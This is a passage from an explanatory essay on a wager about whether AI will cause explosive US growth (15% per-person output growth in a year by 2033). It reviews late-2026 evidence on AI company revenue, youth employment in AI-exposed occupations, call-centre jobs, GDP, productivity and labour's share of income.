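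y<sub>Q</sub> ≥ 1.15 × (the highest y<sub>t</sub> in any quarter up to Q − 4)

The comparison with the previous peak rules out a rebound from a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3% that year but wouldn't count, because it would still be below its old peak. Under another clause, only human beings count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

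The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that calculates GDP. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. But the bureau revises its estimates as more data arrive, so if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet. If no quarter has qualified when the bureau first publishes its estimate for the end of 2033, the other side wins, unless that figure also falls in the range that requires a third estimate.

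Nobody has to decide what a machine understands, how many mistakes to allow or which people to compare it with. A neutral arbiter steps in only if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because the bureau stops publishing the series. The terms don't require AI to have caused the growth, though it's hard to think of another cause big enough.

The bet is clear, but it distinguishes only between explosive growth and everything else. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, living standards would double in a little over seven years, and Moll and Ho would still win the bet. It is therefore reasonable to favour Moll, as Alex Tabarrok does in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, even for someone who expects AI to matter a great deal. Tabarrok also calls the disagreement genuine and important.

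The 20% is also only a rough guide to what either side believes. The payments are adjusted for inflation, but MacAskill's side gets paid only if people become much richer, when an extra $100,000 may matter less. A bettor in that position should want better odds than their true probability implies. The opposite can happen with bets on unemployment. In the discussion of *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, a bet on whether US unemployment will stay below 8% in 2027, one commenter points out that the money would be worth more to them if they were right.

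*Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, offers a smaller bet with a lower threshold. It stakes $100 that the United States will have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. ITIF would lose if the number of white-collar jobs fell even modestly, whatever the cause.

### Where the economy stands in late 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's share at about $50 billion in late November.

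That is a lot for two companies but only about 0.3% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion. Hanson had argued that if prediction technology were about to automate half of all jobs, the industry selling it would soon take a similar fraction of the world's income. AI revenue is far below that share. But Hanson's test works only if sellers capture most of the value. If a firm replaces a $50,000 employee with $2,000 of computing, the AI company's revenue is only 4% of the wages saved, so revenue could stay fairly small while many jobs disappeared.

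The clearest sign that AI affects jobs is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million people a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the records rose by about 6%.

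Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

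Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada, by contrast, had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slump in youth hiring could explain the Canadian pattern, but it explains the American one less easily because young Americans in less exposed jobs did well. AI has probably reduced openings for some young Americans, but by less than 19%.

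Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), and the decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. But the industry in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November. A global fall of about 2% a year is noticeable, but well within what Hanson would call business as usual.

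US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) and 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*), so growth over the four quarters was about 2.2%. Growth per person was slightly lower because the population also grew. At 2% a year, an economy takes about seven years to grow by 15%, so MacAskill's side needs about seven years of ordinary growth in a single year.

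Much of the recent growth came from building AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs is never useful, although imported chips don't add to the total because the calculation subtracts imports.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of whether AI helps people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter and has grown an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019. That average is clearly above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. The improvement began about three years before ChatGPT was released.

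Labour's share of output has fallen to 52.7%, another record low. That is about five points below Hanson's 2014 figure of 58%, a slower decline over twelve years than the six-point drop in the decade before his bet. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the growing gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

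Whether AI has already had a "major impact" depends on which of these measures the phrase refers to:

| Possible meaning | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year | met |
| AI investment noticeably raises national growth | met |
| Some groups of workers find fewer openings | probably met |
| Productivity grows well above its long-run rate | not met |
| Jobs disappear across the whole economy | not met |
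| Labour's share of income falls below 40% | not met |
| Output per person grows by 15% in a year | not met |

Chace predicted a "profound impact on the job market". The effect may be profound for young Americans who can't find a first job, but the market as a whole has not changed in the way his book described.

### What effects reveal about ability

The last four rows of the table do not show that machines lack common sense. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential very seriously but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than technical progress does. A company adopting AI has to reorganise its work, decide who is responsible for errors and win over its customers. Where the law requires a doctor's signature, a clinic must keep paying a doctor however much the software knows. The Knight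 First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

A dramatic economic effect would be stronger evidence for full human-level common sense in machines than its absence would be against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such an effect next year is 10% if machines already have this ability and 2% if they don't. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 83% if the effect occurs (0.10/0.12), but only to about 48% if it doesn't (0.90/1.88). If economic effects lag far behind the ability, even several years without one would be weak evidence against the ability.

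Economic effects can also come before the ability. Companies are building data centres for the AI they expect to have, and an employer who believes that next year's model will do a trainee's work may stop hiring trainees now. If the expectation turns out to be wrong, the investment and the drop in hiring will still have appeared in the statistics.

Machines don't need common sense to change the economy. In Scholl and Hanson's data, the best sign that a job was highly automated was that equipment set its pace, which a conveyor belt can do without understanding anything. Hanson also quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms asking for advanced AI needed linear regression, a statistical method from the nineteenth century, on tidier data. A call centre could replace half its staff with a chatbot that handles password resets and delivery dates and passes every unusual call to a person.
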